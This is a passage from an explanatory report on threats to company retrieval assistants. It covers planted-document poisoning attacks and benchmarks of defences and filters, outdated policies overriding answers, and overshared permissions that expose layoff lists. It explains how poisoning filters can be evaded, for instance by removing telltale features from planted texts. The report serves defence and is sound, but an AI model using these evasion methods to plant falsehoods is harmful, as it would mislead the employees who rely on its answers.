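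With ten passages and at most one planted, the certified share was 69–71% on multiple-choice questions about recent news, 31–38% on the same kind of question with free-text answers, and 26–36% on Natural Questions. These figures are lower bounds, and accuracy against actual attacks was considerably higher. One small model had a certified share of 38% on the free-text news questions, but it answered 71% correctly without an attack and 72% when falsehoods were planted. Without the defence, it answered 16% correctly under the same attack.

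The guarantee assumes that useful genuine passages outnumber planted ones. When half of the ten passages are planted, the certified share is necessarily zero, because even a person with only those passages could not do better. Xiang and colleagues consider a small k′ reasonable for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to capture most of the top results. It is less reasonable for a narrow company question that few genuine documents address.

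Certification is also limited in practice because it needs the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. It can therefore measure how a system does on a test set, but the employee cannot use it to check whether the answer on her screen is protected.

Separation also lowers accuracy on questions whose answer requires several documents. If one passage gives the rule of two weeks per year and another gives the employee's starting date, neither alone yields the answer of twelve weeks. On HotpotQA, which consists of such questions, Zhou and colleagues found that RobustRAG reduced a small model's accuracy from 71% to 54% even without an attack. Bin Munir and colleagues tested a simplified version with a strict voting rule on the same set and got only 5% correct answers, though they describe this as the extreme end of an adjustable trade-off.

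Zhou and colleagues compared RobustRAG with their own system as the attacker planted more documents. The table gives the success rates of the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Planted documents per question | No defence | RobustRAG | TrustRAG, clustering only | TrustRAG, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 93% | 46% | 2% | 1% |
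| 3 | 97% | 63% | 3% | 1% |
| 5 | 98% | 83% | 6% | 2% |

Voting works best against a single forged document and gets steadily worse as forgeries multiply. Clustering needs several similar texts to find a pattern, so it can help against five planted pages, but detecting a single page is mostly left to voting or the model's own knowledge. The figures for the complete TrustRAG system are impressive, but they come from its developers and from questions that the model could often answer without retrieval.

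### Tracing a bad answer to its source

Once someone notices a wrong answer, the list of retrieved passages narrows the search for its source to a handful of documents. RAGForensics has a language model examine the retrieved texts and identify those that would lead to the wrong answer. RAGOrigin, presented in the 2026 paper *Who Taught the Lie?*, scores each text's responsibility. Xu and colleagues explain that it uses signals from both the retrieval and the response.

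Newer work traces the answer before anyone has complained. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, measure how strongly each word in a passage affects the model:

Influence(xᵢ) = ‖∇ log P(y | x₁, …, xₙ)‖

Here xᵢ is the vector of the i-th token, y is a stock phrase that might begin an answer, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to xᵢ. A large value means that a slight change to this token would make the model much more or less likely to answer. The method, TRACE, collects the most influential words of each retrieved passage and keeps those that recur in several passages. It then repeats the measurement with each of these words in place of y. If influential words recur this time too, TRACE raises an alarm. The recurring words are often the attacker's chosen answer.

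With sensitive settings, TRACE detected more than 90% of poisoned retrievals on almost all of the six small models tested. On Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, it also identified the false answer about 90% of the time. It worked without anyone first suspecting a problem and was faster than a re-implementation of RAGForensics (1.2 seconds per question versus 9.0 on one model). With a more balanced setting, it detected an average of 88% of poisoned retrievals on three of the models and gave false alarms on about 13% of clean questions.

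TRACE looks for passages that agree on an answer, so it can mistake agreement among honest documents for poisoning. When the researchers assembled 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate rose to 39%. TRACE should also normally miss a single planted page, because its settings require a word to recur in at least three of the five passages at the first step. The method also needs the model's gradients, which a company that rents a closed model does not have.

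### Thirteen attacks against seven defences

Developers of a defence choose the attacks, data and settings they test it on. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) put 13 attacks and seven defences through the same tests, and the defences performed much worse than in the papers that introduced them.

Defenses that change the prompt or the retrieval procedure helped against attacks that make the assistant refuse to answer, but did little against planted false answers. Defenses that try to detect planted texts had negligible effect on most attacks. Hybrid defenses, which combine detection with changes to the prompt or the system, did best but prevented only part of the damage. The attacks also worked on agents that use retrieval, though they were somewhat less effective in conversations of several turns.

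To test how the store's contents affect attacks, the researchers made two enlarged versions of each question set by adding more texts that contain the correct answer and closely match the question. The table shows how this affected the success rates of PoisonedRAG and of the more persistent form of CorruptRAG, the attack that presents its falsehood as an update.

| Question set | Attack | Original store | Some correct texts added | Many correct texts added |
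|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PoisonedRAG | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Natural Questions | CorruptRAG | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| HotpotQA | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 20% | 5% |
| HotpotQA | CorruptRAG | 99% | 47% | 12% |
| MS-MARCO | PoisonedRAG | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| MS-MARCO | CorruptRAG | 96% | 66% | 44% |

The genuine texts seem to work mainly by pushing the planted ones out of the top results, since the planted texts were retrieved far less often from the enlarged stores. Extra copies of the true rule can therefore help against a forged update by making it less likely to be retrieved, though a forged page that does reach the context may still persuade the model.

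A company could use this by stating its severance rule in the policy, the staff handbook and the intranet FAQ. It would then have to update every copy whenever the rule changes. Some filters could also mistake the copies for planted documents, because five genuine pages that agree with one another resemble the pattern that TRACE and TrustRAG flag as suspicious.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

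Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found that the test data explains much of why a filter can do so well in its own paper and so badly in a benchmark. The code released with PoisonedRAG repeats the target question in every text it plants, so a filter can score well by recognising the repeated question, whatever else the text claims.

Eight of 21 published evaluations of defences verifiably used planted texts with this trace. Another five used texts with a different giveaway, such as an unusual length or a repeated fragment. For six, the published material was not enough to tell. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate at the threshold the filter would use in practice, so they do not show how many harmless documents it would block.

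Only one of the evaluations reported a measure of ranking, the one most common in other work on detectors. A filter gives each passage a suspicion score S, and the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen planted passage scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUROC = P(S(planted) > S(harmless))

Ties count as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ordering. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing filters but risky to rely on when choosing one. If five harmless passages score between 0.01 and 0.05 and two planted ones score 0.2 and 0.3, the ordering is perfect and the AUROC is 1. But a filter set to block only scores above 0.5 would miss both planted passages.

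Kumar and Sahaym's own filter, a trained classifier, failed in this way. On a medical collection, it originally missed none of the planted texts. After the researchers removed a telltale feature of those texts, its AUROC was still 0.953, but at its working threshold it missed 98.6% of them. With a threshold chosen to block 5% of harmless passages, it would have missed 32.1%, so changing the threshold could have recovered part of the loss. The original perfect score was weak evidence that the filter worked well, because a detector that only counted words achieved it too.

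RAGuard, by contrast, ranked texts less accurately when the researchers removed the repeated question from PoisonedRAG's published texts and changed nothing else. Its AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758, and its miss rate rose from 0.191 to 0.763. Moving the threshold would not have restored the ranking. The drop is consistent with RAGuard's design, because one of its three tests checks for excessive similarity to the question. The retriever still found 93% of the altered texts, so they remained a threat.

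The same experiment covered several other filters. "Blocked" in the table means the share of harmless passages that the filter removed.

| Filter | Missed, with the trace | Blocked, with the trace | Missed, without it | Blocked, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity threshold | 100% | 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |
| RAGuard | 19.1% | 6.5% | 76.3% | 6.1% |
| TrustRAG, clustering only | 0% | 14.9% | 7.0% | 15.3% |
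| RAGDefender | 4.5% | 2.5% | 17.2% | 11.7% |

TrustRAG and RAGDefender, another method that looks for groups of similar texts, held up much better. Both detect the similarity among five planted documents, which remains when the repeated question is removed. But when the researchers ran TrustRAG's published code on the top five results for each of 100 questions, all five were planted in 86 cases, and in 84 cases the filter left the model with no passages, which prevented the false answer but didn't supply a true one. On a collection of financial documents, the clustering stage removed 66.5% of the harmless passages, possibly because legitimate financial reports also resemble each other.

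The study is small, as its authors acknowledge. Each result uses 40 questions, one retriever, no reranker and a store of 21,000 to 34,000 documents, where other work uses millions. They ran TrustRAG and RAGDefender from the original code but had to rebuild RAGuard and others, and an error in one rebuilt filter had produced a badly wrong result in an earlier draft. Three of their four collections contain planted texts that they generated from published templates. Their method for predicting which tests are too easy works for whole collections but predicted the wrong direction for 40 of 90 individual combinations of collection, attack and filter. They propose no defence, and an attacker who knew their classifier got 97.7% of planted documents past it.

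None of this undermines the main comparison, which used the attack's original texts and changed one thing. The exact figures for RAGuard could well differ with its developers' code, but the survey found no public repository for it.

### When planted documents are rare

Filter tests usually contain plenty of planted documents. A real store, one hopes, contains few, and this changes what a false-positive rate means. If π is the planted share of the passages that a filter screens, then the number of harmless passages it blocks for each planted one it catches is

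[false-positive rate × (1 − π)] / [(1 − miss rate) × π]

With the rates that Kumar and Sahaym measured for RAGuard, this gives:

| Planted share of screened passages | Harmless blocked per planted caught, with the trace | The same, without the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 25 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80 | 257 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 803 | 2,574 |

In a laboratory test where half of the passages are planted, the filter catches about twelve planted passages for each harmless one it blocks. When only one passage in a thousand is planted, the same filter blocks 80 harmless passages for each planted one. To block only one harmless passage per planted one in that case, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.08% instead of 6.5%.

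A newer filter would also block far more harmless passages than planted ones when planted passages are rare. *GuardRAG* (2026) reports that its filter removes at least 95% of planted documents on average in its main tests and, to its credit, also reports that it removes at most 10% of harmless ones. At those limits, with one planted passage in a thousand, it would block about 105 harmless passages for each planted one it caught.

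Whether this matters depends on how much harm losing a passage does. Suppose employees ask the assistant 1,000 questions and it retrieves ten passages for each. Ten of the 10,000 passages are planted, each aimed at a different question. At its better rates, RAGuard would catch eight of the ten and block about 650 harmless passages. Losing one passage does little damage where several support the same answer. But if every answer depended on a single passage, about 65 questions would lose the passage needed to answer them, while eight would be protected from a false one.

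Kumar and Sahaym's general rule is that a filter should block a passage when the probability that it is planted is at least 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the harm of letting a planted passage through divided by the harm of blocking a harmless one. In the example, a passage that RAGuard flags has only a 1.2% probability of being planted. Blocking it is worthwhile if letting a planted passage through does more than 80 times the harm of blocking a harmless one. That may be true for a page of bank details that the agent will use to send money, but probably isn't for the canteen's opening hours. A system can also pass flagged documents to a person instead of blocking them, but that person would have to check about 80 harmless documents for each planted one.

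Tracing avoids much of this problem because it usually starts from an answer that someone already distrusts. If one in ten of the passages behind reported answers is planted, instead of one in a thousand, the same error rates produce about a hundredth as many false alarms for each planted document found. But somebody has to report the answer first, and the employee who reads "four weeks" with a link to an official-looking page may have no reason to report it.

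## Outdated documents that override correct answers

The assistant can answer "six weeks" even if nobody has planted a page. This happens when the old severance policy reaches the model's context and influences the answer more than the current policy does.

### Why old versions keep coming back

A policy and its replacement usually share most of their words, so a search that finds one will normally find the other. The store cannot use similarity to remove old versions either, because an update resembles the original about as closely as a restatement does. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* tested 98 pairs of statements and found an average cosine similarity of 0.812 for contradictions and 0.800 for duplicates.

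With 22 contradictions and 32 duplicates, a gap of 0.012 is too small to show that updates are generally closer than duplicates. The overlap between the groups matters more. Cosine similarity detected duplicates among all the pairs with an AUROC of 0.59, where guessing would give 0.5. Even at the best threshold, 0.98, only 10 of the 15 pairs above it were duplicates, so a store that discarded everything above it as repetition would have lost five statements that weren't duplicates.

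In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) used monthly Wikipedia snapshots to collect 96,124 questions whose answers had changed. They then built a search engine that holds both the old and the new articles. Its keyword search returned a document with the current answer in the top five results for 87% of the questions tested, and a document with an outdated answer for 88%.

### An old passage beside a current one

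Retrieving both versions would be harmless if the model reliably picked the current one. Ouyang and colleagues tested this with three open models from 2024. They gave each model one passage with the current answer and six passages on the same subject that didn't answer the question. They then replaced one of the six with an outdated passage and repeated the test. The models received the current date, each document's last modification date, and an instruction to prefer the most current information.

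| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.6% | 79.8% | 4.6% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.9% | 70.0% | 6.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.9% | 54.3% | 4.6% | 20.9% |

In the remaining cases the model gave no definite answer. A single outdated passage made wrong answers three to five times as common, even though the context always included the current answer.

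The order of the passages also mattered, but differently for each model. Llama 70B answered 86% of questions correctly with the newest passage first and 73% with the oldest first, while Qwen answered 38% and 60% correctly. An operator who switches models may therefore have to test the order again.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell which passages were up to date. Llama 70B answered wrongly 4% of the time when it judged both the old and the current passage correctly. The error rate was 36% when it identified the old passage as outdated but failed to identify the current one as current, so a model can evidently classify a document as outdated and still use it.

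### When the model already knew the answer

An old document can also make a model abandon an answer it learned in training. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied this with 317 reversals, which are recommendations or rules that were once right but no longer apply: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in platform policy. An example of a legal reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. The old documents in the test all derive from dated official sources. Ahmed and colleagues call the failure "stale-document poisoning", although nobody has planted the documents.

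Their main measure is

Pₘ = (1/|Eₘ|) · Σ 1[ŷₘ(qᵢ, dᵢ, t) ≠ yᵢ*], summed over the questions i in Eₘ

Pₘ is the share of model m's correct answers that become wrong when the model is given an outdated document. Eₘ is the set of questions the model answers correctly without any document. For each question qᵢ in that set, dᵢ is the outdated document, t is a date after the document stopped applying, ŷₘ is the model's answer and yᵢ* is the correct answer. The bracket equals 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. If a model answers 50 questions correctly without documents and gets 15 of them wrong with outdated ones, its Pₘ is 30%.

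On the medical questions, one outdated document overturned 30% of Llama 8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen 7B's. The prompt gave the document's year and contained no instruction to trust it. When the researchers instructed the models to follow the document wherever it conflicted with their prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. The instruction made 19 more answers wrong in each model and corrected none.

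A company may include such an instruction because it wants its assistant to answer from company documents. But the higher figures partly measure how closely models follow that instruction. A model that repeats an old recommendation because it was instructed to hasn't necessarily misjudged the document, so the 30% and 37% figures are better evidence of misplaced trust.

A misleading label can have a similar effect. Without the instruction, calling the old document "most current" raised Qwen's rate from 37% to 61%, though it hardly changed Llama's. Once the instruction was in place, the label made no detectable difference to either model's rate.

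Outside medicine the rates were mostly lower. In the table, the version with the instruction also used the "most current" label.

| Subject | Qwen 7B, no instruction | Qwen 7B, with instruction | Llama 8B, no instruction | Llama 8B, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44% | 62% | 17% | 20% |
| Software | 29% | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Platform policy | 41% | 54% | 15% | 42% |

Each figure is based on 37 to 60 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Larger models were not consistently safer. With the instruction, Llama 70B lost 17% of its correct answers in software, the lowest rate among the four open models, and 91% in medicine, the highest.

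GPT-5.5, a model from April 2026, answered 83 medical questions correctly on its own but got 74 of them (89%) wrong when given a single outdated document. The same happened with 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper does not explicitly state which instruction GPT-5.5 received. It reports the result beside those for the instruction to follow the document, so the natural comparison is with the 66–91% of correct medical answers that the open models lost under that instruction, rather than with the 30% and 37%.

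The same instruction worked well when the document was current. Ahmed and colleagues gave six open models the up-to-date document for each medical question. No correct answer became wrong, and the models corrected 97–100% of the answers they had got wrong without the document. An operator who tested an assistant only with current documents would see it use retrieval almost perfectly.

Pₘ does not cover the severance question, because no model has learned this company's policy in training. The model has no correct answer for the old policy to override, so the old policy only supplies a wrong one. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) tested models on invented company facts of this kind. Each question came with one correct document among outdated, false and irrelevant ones, and the models did not receive the documents'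 recorded dates. With ordinary text generation, three models of 2 to 14 billion parameters answered 11–18% of the questions correctly when given five documents and 7–11% when given ten. Choosing a document at random would find the correct one 20% and 10% of the time, respectively. The results suggest that small models do badly when they have neither dates nor prior knowledge to guide them. However, the test doesn't separate the harm done by outdated documents from that done by false ones, and nobody has checked its automatic grading against human judgement.

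### Publication dates and expiry dates

Ahmed and colleagues ran a separate test to find out whether dates would help a model decide when to trust a document. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the old rule stopped applying. Each model read the same old text twice, once with the current date set before the rule ended and once with it set afterwards, and chose between the old answer and the new one. Nothing else in the prompt changed. The measure is

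Gₘ = Rₘ(1) − Rₘ(0)

Rₘ(1) is the share of questions on which the model gives the old answer while the document is still valid, and Rₘ(0) is that share after the document has expired. A model that always switches at the right time scores 1, and a model that ignores the date scores 0.

| Model | Dates only | Expiry stated in a sentence | Expiry stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
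| Llama 8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

With dates alone, Qwen 72B made the required switch on 6 of the 50 questions. When the prompt stated when the old rule ended, it made the switch on all 50.

The poor result for dates alone is partly due to missing information. A publication date does not show when a rule ended, and a model that has never learned of the change cannot work it out. A ten-year-old policy may still be in force while a ten-month-old one has lapsed. If the expiry date is stated, the model only has to compare two dates, which large models do almost perfectly and small ones often don't. This is encouraging for companies, since recording an end date is much easier than teaching a model to guess it.

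To check that the date was driving the answers, the researchers copied the two large models' internal state at the position of the current date from the prompt where the document was valid into the one where it had expired. In Qwen 72B this moved the preference towards the old answer by 23.08 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities), compared with 23.07 for changing the date itself. The same operation around the publication date, which never changed, moved the preference by only 0.04. The experiment used up to 20 questions per model, all of which the model already switched on correctly. The parts of the network involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers, so the models probably have no separate mechanism for recognising outdated text.

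Dates are more useful when the model can compare two documents. *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) presented models with conflicting sources and found that they strongly and consistently followed the more recent one, generally more so when it came later in the prompt. The sources' dates influenced the models more than explicit information about the sources' reliability did. This suits a store of documents written in good faith, but it is worrying if someone can plant a document with a recent date.

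Asking the model to flag outdated documents is not enough either. Ahmed and colleagues had the two small models label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 8B labelled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Qwen 7B labelled 76 of the outdated ones uncertain and only one superseded. In a separate prompt, Ahmed and colleagues then instructed the models to follow the document. Llama failed on 35 of 53 questions whose document it had labelled superseded, and Qwen failed on 36 of 49 whose document it had labelled uncertain.

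### Ranking by date and decay with age

A system can also use dates earlier, to keep old documents out of the context. Ahmed and colleagues tested a reranker with this score:

score = (similarity + recency) / 2 + bonus

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the document and the question. Recency is the document's year, scaled from 0 for the oldest document in the index to 1 for the newest. The bonus is 0.1 if the text contains explicit language about one rule superseding another, and 0 otherwise.

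For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones. With correct dates, the reranker reduced the share of harmed answers in medicine and law by between 4.6 percentage points (Qwen 7B in medicine, from 60.9% to 56.3%) and 10.0 points (the same model in law, from 64.0% to 54.0%). GPT-4o's share fell by about nine points in each subject. More than half of the answers were still harmed in every case. These shares appear to be out of all the questions, including those the model would have got wrong without a document, so they are not directly comparable with Pₘ.

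When dates were missing, three of the four comparisons improved by one to four points and the fourth got slightly worse. The reranker never selected the current document in any of the four subjects when the dates were wrong, so ordinary search did better. Sorting by date had worked far better in Murshed's test, where the dates were trustworthy.

A gentler method lets a document lose weight gradually as it ages. Syed, Silaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Chronofy*, use the form

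w = q · c · exp(−β · Δt)

where q is the reliability of the source, c the strength of the match in meaning, Δt the document's age and β a decay rate for that type of fact. If age is in years, a β of 0.69 halves the weight every year. Suppose that the current severance policy is one year old, the superseded one is six years old and the planted page appeared this morning. If they are equal in other respects, their weights are 0.5, 0.016 and 1. The decay all but eliminates the outdated policy, but it favours the forgery over the genuine rule.

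Decay, which ranks documents lower as they age, can make current documents harder to find even when nobody has forged anything. In tests by Ouyang and colleagues, decay reduced the chance of finding an outdated document in the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the chance of finding a current one from 87% to 70%. An old document can still apply, and decay may rank it below newer pages that do not answer the question.

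Syed and colleagues found something similar when they tested a complete system on 897 news questions. Ordinary retrieval produced 45.0% correct answers, and favouring recent documents lowered this to 38.1%. Accuracy rose to 48.8% when the researchers supplied the time each question was about and the system favoured documents from around then. It reached only 45.9% when the system had to extract the time from the question itself. News questions often concern a particular moment in the past, and the newest article is the wrong source for those. The newest severance policy is likewise the wrong source for a former employee who asks what she was due when she left two years ago.

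Decay can help if the rate is well chosen. On a large database of political events, it raised the retrieval score from 0.197 to 0.293, while ranking by recency alone cut the score to 0.105. A score of 1 means that the right item always comes first. But the right rate is hard to know in advance. The right rate was 0 for medical diagnoses, which stay relevant indefinitely, and 0.05 for laboratory results. For political events, it was 0.3 in one database and 10 in another, although the two may measure time differently.

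Gradual decay is also a poor model of how a company rule ages. The severance policy applies in full until a new policy replaces it, and then it no longer applies to new cases. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that their formula cannot represent such sudden changes.

### Validity periods and supersession

The alternative is to record when each fact starts and stops applying. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* presents MemStrata, a system that does this automatically. It breaks a statement into a subject, a relation and a value, for example "severance pay", "weeks per year of service" and "one". If a later statement has the same subject and relation but the value "two", MemStrata closes the old entry's validity period, links that entry to its successor and opens a period for the new one. This step is called supersession. Searches return only entries whose period is still open, so the model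 never sees the old value. The old entry stays in the store in case someone asks about the past.

The rule needs no similarity threshold. Its developer tested it on 90 changes to software facts, such as renamed functions and new version numbers. When the model had to answer, it gave the outdated value on 15–40% of questions with ordinary retrieval, depending on the type of change, and on 0–3% with MemStrata. The 15% was for version numbers, where a model can guess that the higher number is newer.

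The paper's headline accuracy figures, 95–100% for MemStrata and 20–47% for the ordinary system, exaggerate the difference because the ordinary system could decline to answer and often did. When both systems had to answer, the ranges were 93–100% and 63–85%. The test sentences were also easy to process, since each followed a template in which one value changed. MemStrata extracted facts correctly from these sentences about 97% of the time, but from messier text only about 44% of the time. A real severance policy may depend on grade, country and hiring date, so it is closer to the messier text. All the answers came from one small model, and the author, Neeraj Yadav, has a commercial interest in MemStrata.

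A follow-up, *Temporal Validity on Real Software Histories* (Yadav, 2026), started from 707 real corrections to public software projects and kept the 130 (18.4%) that changed a single identifiable value. When required to answer, ordinary retrieval gave the outdated value on 36% of questions, or 38% with a language model added as a reranker. MemStrata's rate was close to zero. The test included only changes that MemStrata's own extraction step could read, so the result shows that the supersession rule works once a fact is in the right form, but not what happens to the other four fifths of changes.

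The early MemStrata tests also suggest an option for operators who don't want a new memory system. In one test, the old statements carried an explicit "outdated" marker, and removing it lowered the accuracy of a conventional system with a reranker by 14 points. Yadav treats the marker as contamination because it lets a system pass without keeping track of time. A company has no reason to avoid such markers, and could print "superseded" on every passage of the old severance policy instead of only on its cover.

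Leaving the old version out is even safer, at least with a small model. In *When Old Facts Return* (Yadav, 2026), a model with 7 billion parameters gave the outdated value on 0.8% of questions when it received only the current fact, and on 14.6% when it received a sentence stating both what the value had been and what it was now. The large models in the expiry test by Ahmed and colleagues handled explicit time limits much better, but they also had nothing to gain from reading an expired rule.

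For whole documents, *ContextNest* (2026) describes a store whose searches return only versions marked as published. The store keeps earlier versions in a separate history. An index that also covers this history can return them in searches, so the separation has to apply to search as well as storage.

An agent's own notes are harder to keep current, because no department issues them and nobody withdraws them. If the assistant noted last year that "she would receive six weeks" of severance, marking the old policy as expired does not remove that note. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 scenarios in which something an agent remembered about a user was no longer true. The models often accepted outdated assumptions in a question, and they struggled when a change in one fact made a related memory invalid. *PACMI* (2026) proposes storing memories in a graph that records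 the evidence each memory depends on. When the severance rule changes, the system could then also find the six-week note and keep it as a historical record. Notes about who may open a folder go out of date in the same way.

### When the newest document is the wrong one

Basic supersession assumes that the last statement to arrive is the current one. This assumption fails when an agent opens an old file. Yadav tested this by feeding every old statement from the 130 software changes into MemStrata again after the new ones. Its accuracy fell from 98.5% to 10.8%, and 88.5% of its answers gave the old value, because it had treated each repeated statement as a new change and retired the correct value. Ordinary retrieval, which retires nothing, still answered 53.1% correctly.

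MemStrata's accuracy returned to 97.7% when a simple guard stopped it from reinstating any value it had already retired. Yadav added the guard after seeing the failure and tested it on the same cases, so the figure is no surprise. Organisations also sometimes go back to an old rule, which the guard would wrongly reject.

No rule can reliably identify the current policy from the statements alone. Suppose the store receives three statements about severance in this order: one week per year, two weeks, one week. If the company doubled the payment and someone later reopened the old policy, two weeks is correct. If the company doubled the payment and then reversed the decision, one week is correct. The system receives identical input in both cases, so it must give the same answer and will be wrong in one of them. To tell the cases apart, it needs evidence from outside the text that a change took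 place, such as a record of who issued the policy and when it took effect.

In the ordinary test, without repeated statements, sorting everything by arrival time gave outdated values on only 0.8% of questions, but the system attempted only 72 of the 130. This was probably because recent statements about other subjects crowded out the slightly older one that held the answer. An assistant that always prefers the newest document could similarly miss the severance policy if unrelated documents, such as canteen menus, were updated more recently.

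Modification dates are a weak guide even to when a rule was written. Fang, Tao and colleagues note in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) that most updates to web pages are minor, and that correcting a typo can reset the page's displayed date. If someone fixes a spelling mistake in the superseded severance policy, it may then have the most recent date of any policy in the store.

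The same study tested whether an invented date alone can change how a language model ranks passages. The researchers dated the passage in 100th place 2025 and each higher passage one year earlier, then had the model rank them again. All seven models, from 2024 or earlier, moved the seemingly newer passages up, making the top ten 0.8 to 4.8 years "newer" on average. Because neighboring passages were dated one year apart, this amounts to an average shift of only about one to five places, although individual passages moved by as many as 95. When a model chose between two equally relevant passages, giving one a recent date and the other an old one reversed up to 25% of preferences. Dates thus had a modest effect on most rankings and a larger one on close calls, which include the choice between two versions of a policy.

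An attacker can exploit a system's preference for newer documents. CorruptRAG already succeeds by presenting false information as an update. Under the reranking formula tested by Ahmed and colleagues, such a page would receive the full 0.5 for being the newest document and could receive another 0.1 for stating that it replaces an earlier rule. Replacing old rules without checking the source of the new ones could be worse. If MemStrata accepted the planted four-week rule as the latest value, it would stop returning the genuine twelve-week rule, whereas ordinary retrieval might return both.

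Yadav likewise concludes from the repeated statements that a document's claim to correct or reverse something must not give it the authority to do so. Evidence of a change has to come from a system that the document's author does not control. For the severance rule, the personnel department's publishing system could record when each policy starts and ends, and the assistant could ignore any other attempt to replace a policy, however recent. This would stop both the planted page and the reopened file. It would not help if the department issued a new policy and forgot to close the old one.

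## Sources open to more people than they should be

The assistant can show the draft layoff list to the wrong person in three ways:

- Oversharing: the folder is open to all staff, so the list passes the assistant's permission check whichever employee asks.
- The confused deputy: only the personnel department can open the folder, but the assistant works through an account that can read everything. The employee asks, and the assistant uses its own access on her behalf.
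- A cached permission: the employee worked in personnel until last month and could open the folder then. The assistant relies on a copy of the permissions from that time.

To fix oversharing, someone has to restrict who can open the folder. More careful permission checks don't help, because the existing check already applies the folder's settings correctly. Checks do address the other two problems: for the confused deputy, the system needs to check the permissions of the person asking, and for a cached permission, it needs to check again.

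### Files that nobody could find

A folder can stay open to a whole company for years without trouble if nobody knows what is in it. To read a layoff list stored there, an employee would have to suspect it exists, find the right site and recognise the file by its name. But a retrieval-augmented agent can search everything she has permission to read whenever she asks a question, and because it compares meanings, it can find the list even if her question shares no words with it.

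Suppose 2,000 employees can open a layoff list, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across it before the announcement. The expected number of readers is 0.2. If an AI assistant raises the chance to 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 20, even though nobody has changed the permissions.

*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), a December article in Fortune, starts with a comic video in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her first-quarter goals. Copilot advises her to plan around losing her job in February, citing a restructuring file marked "Don't Share". The employee is fictional, but Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity told Fortune that his company had seen many cases of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had access. He gave no figures with the remark, and Zenity sells products for controlling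 agents.

Microsoft says Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. By that reasoning, a leaked layoff list results from the customer's own settings, which the customer can correct. Microsoft also calls oversharing one of the most common risks of introducing Copilot, and it publishes a plan for cleaning up permissions. Bargury replies that companies built their permission systems for humans, assuming that enough friction would deter overly curious people. Agents don't get tired or frustrated, so that friction no longer protects the data.

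Both can be right, since Microsoft is describing who may open a file and Bargury is describing how likely anyone is to find it. Microsoft also can't tell from the settings that a manager meant an open folder for only five people. But a company that tolerated open folders did so when finding the list took hours, and it may never have considered the risk that an assistant adds. Microsoft's statement is a poor reason to switch Copilot on before someone has reviewed the permissions.

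### How common oversharing is

*Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports on a September Syskit survey of 327 people responsible for managing Microsoft 365 at US and British organisations with at least 500 employees.

| Answer about the respondent's organisation | Share |
|---|---|
| Has deployed or piloted an AI tool such as Copilot on its Microsoft 365 data | 76% |
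| Completed a thorough review of permissions and oversharing beforehand | 43% |
| Leaves SharePoint sites open to all staff without restrictions | 41% |
| Leaves former employees' files available to active users | 35% |
| Has files shared with "Everyone" | 33% |
| Has a formal policy on what AI agents may access | 22% |
| Lets an agent inherit the full permissions of whoever deployed it | 9% |

Respondents were more confident than their answers justified. Some 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data at any moment, but only 4% could produce a complete access report for an auditor within an hour, and 55% would need a day or longer.

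Two-thirds of organisations surveyed by CoreView in July had delayed or cancelled Copilot over fears that it could expose confidential data (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*). Of these, 73% (about half of all those surveyed) worried that it would bring up internal confidential information. CoreView's chief executive blamed a decade of sharing links and permissions that nobody had cleaned up.

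Syskit and CoreView both sell tools for governing Microsoft 365, so they benefit from alarming survey results. In Syskit's most alarming result, 90% of organisations had experienced or suspected a security incident linked to wrong settings or excessive access in the past two years, but only 39% had confirmed one, and the question was not limited to AI. The answers about settings are more useful, although a file shared with "Everyone" may not contain anything sensitive. Neither survey's published figures include how often an assistant showed someone a file they should not have seen.

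### Agents that can read more than their users

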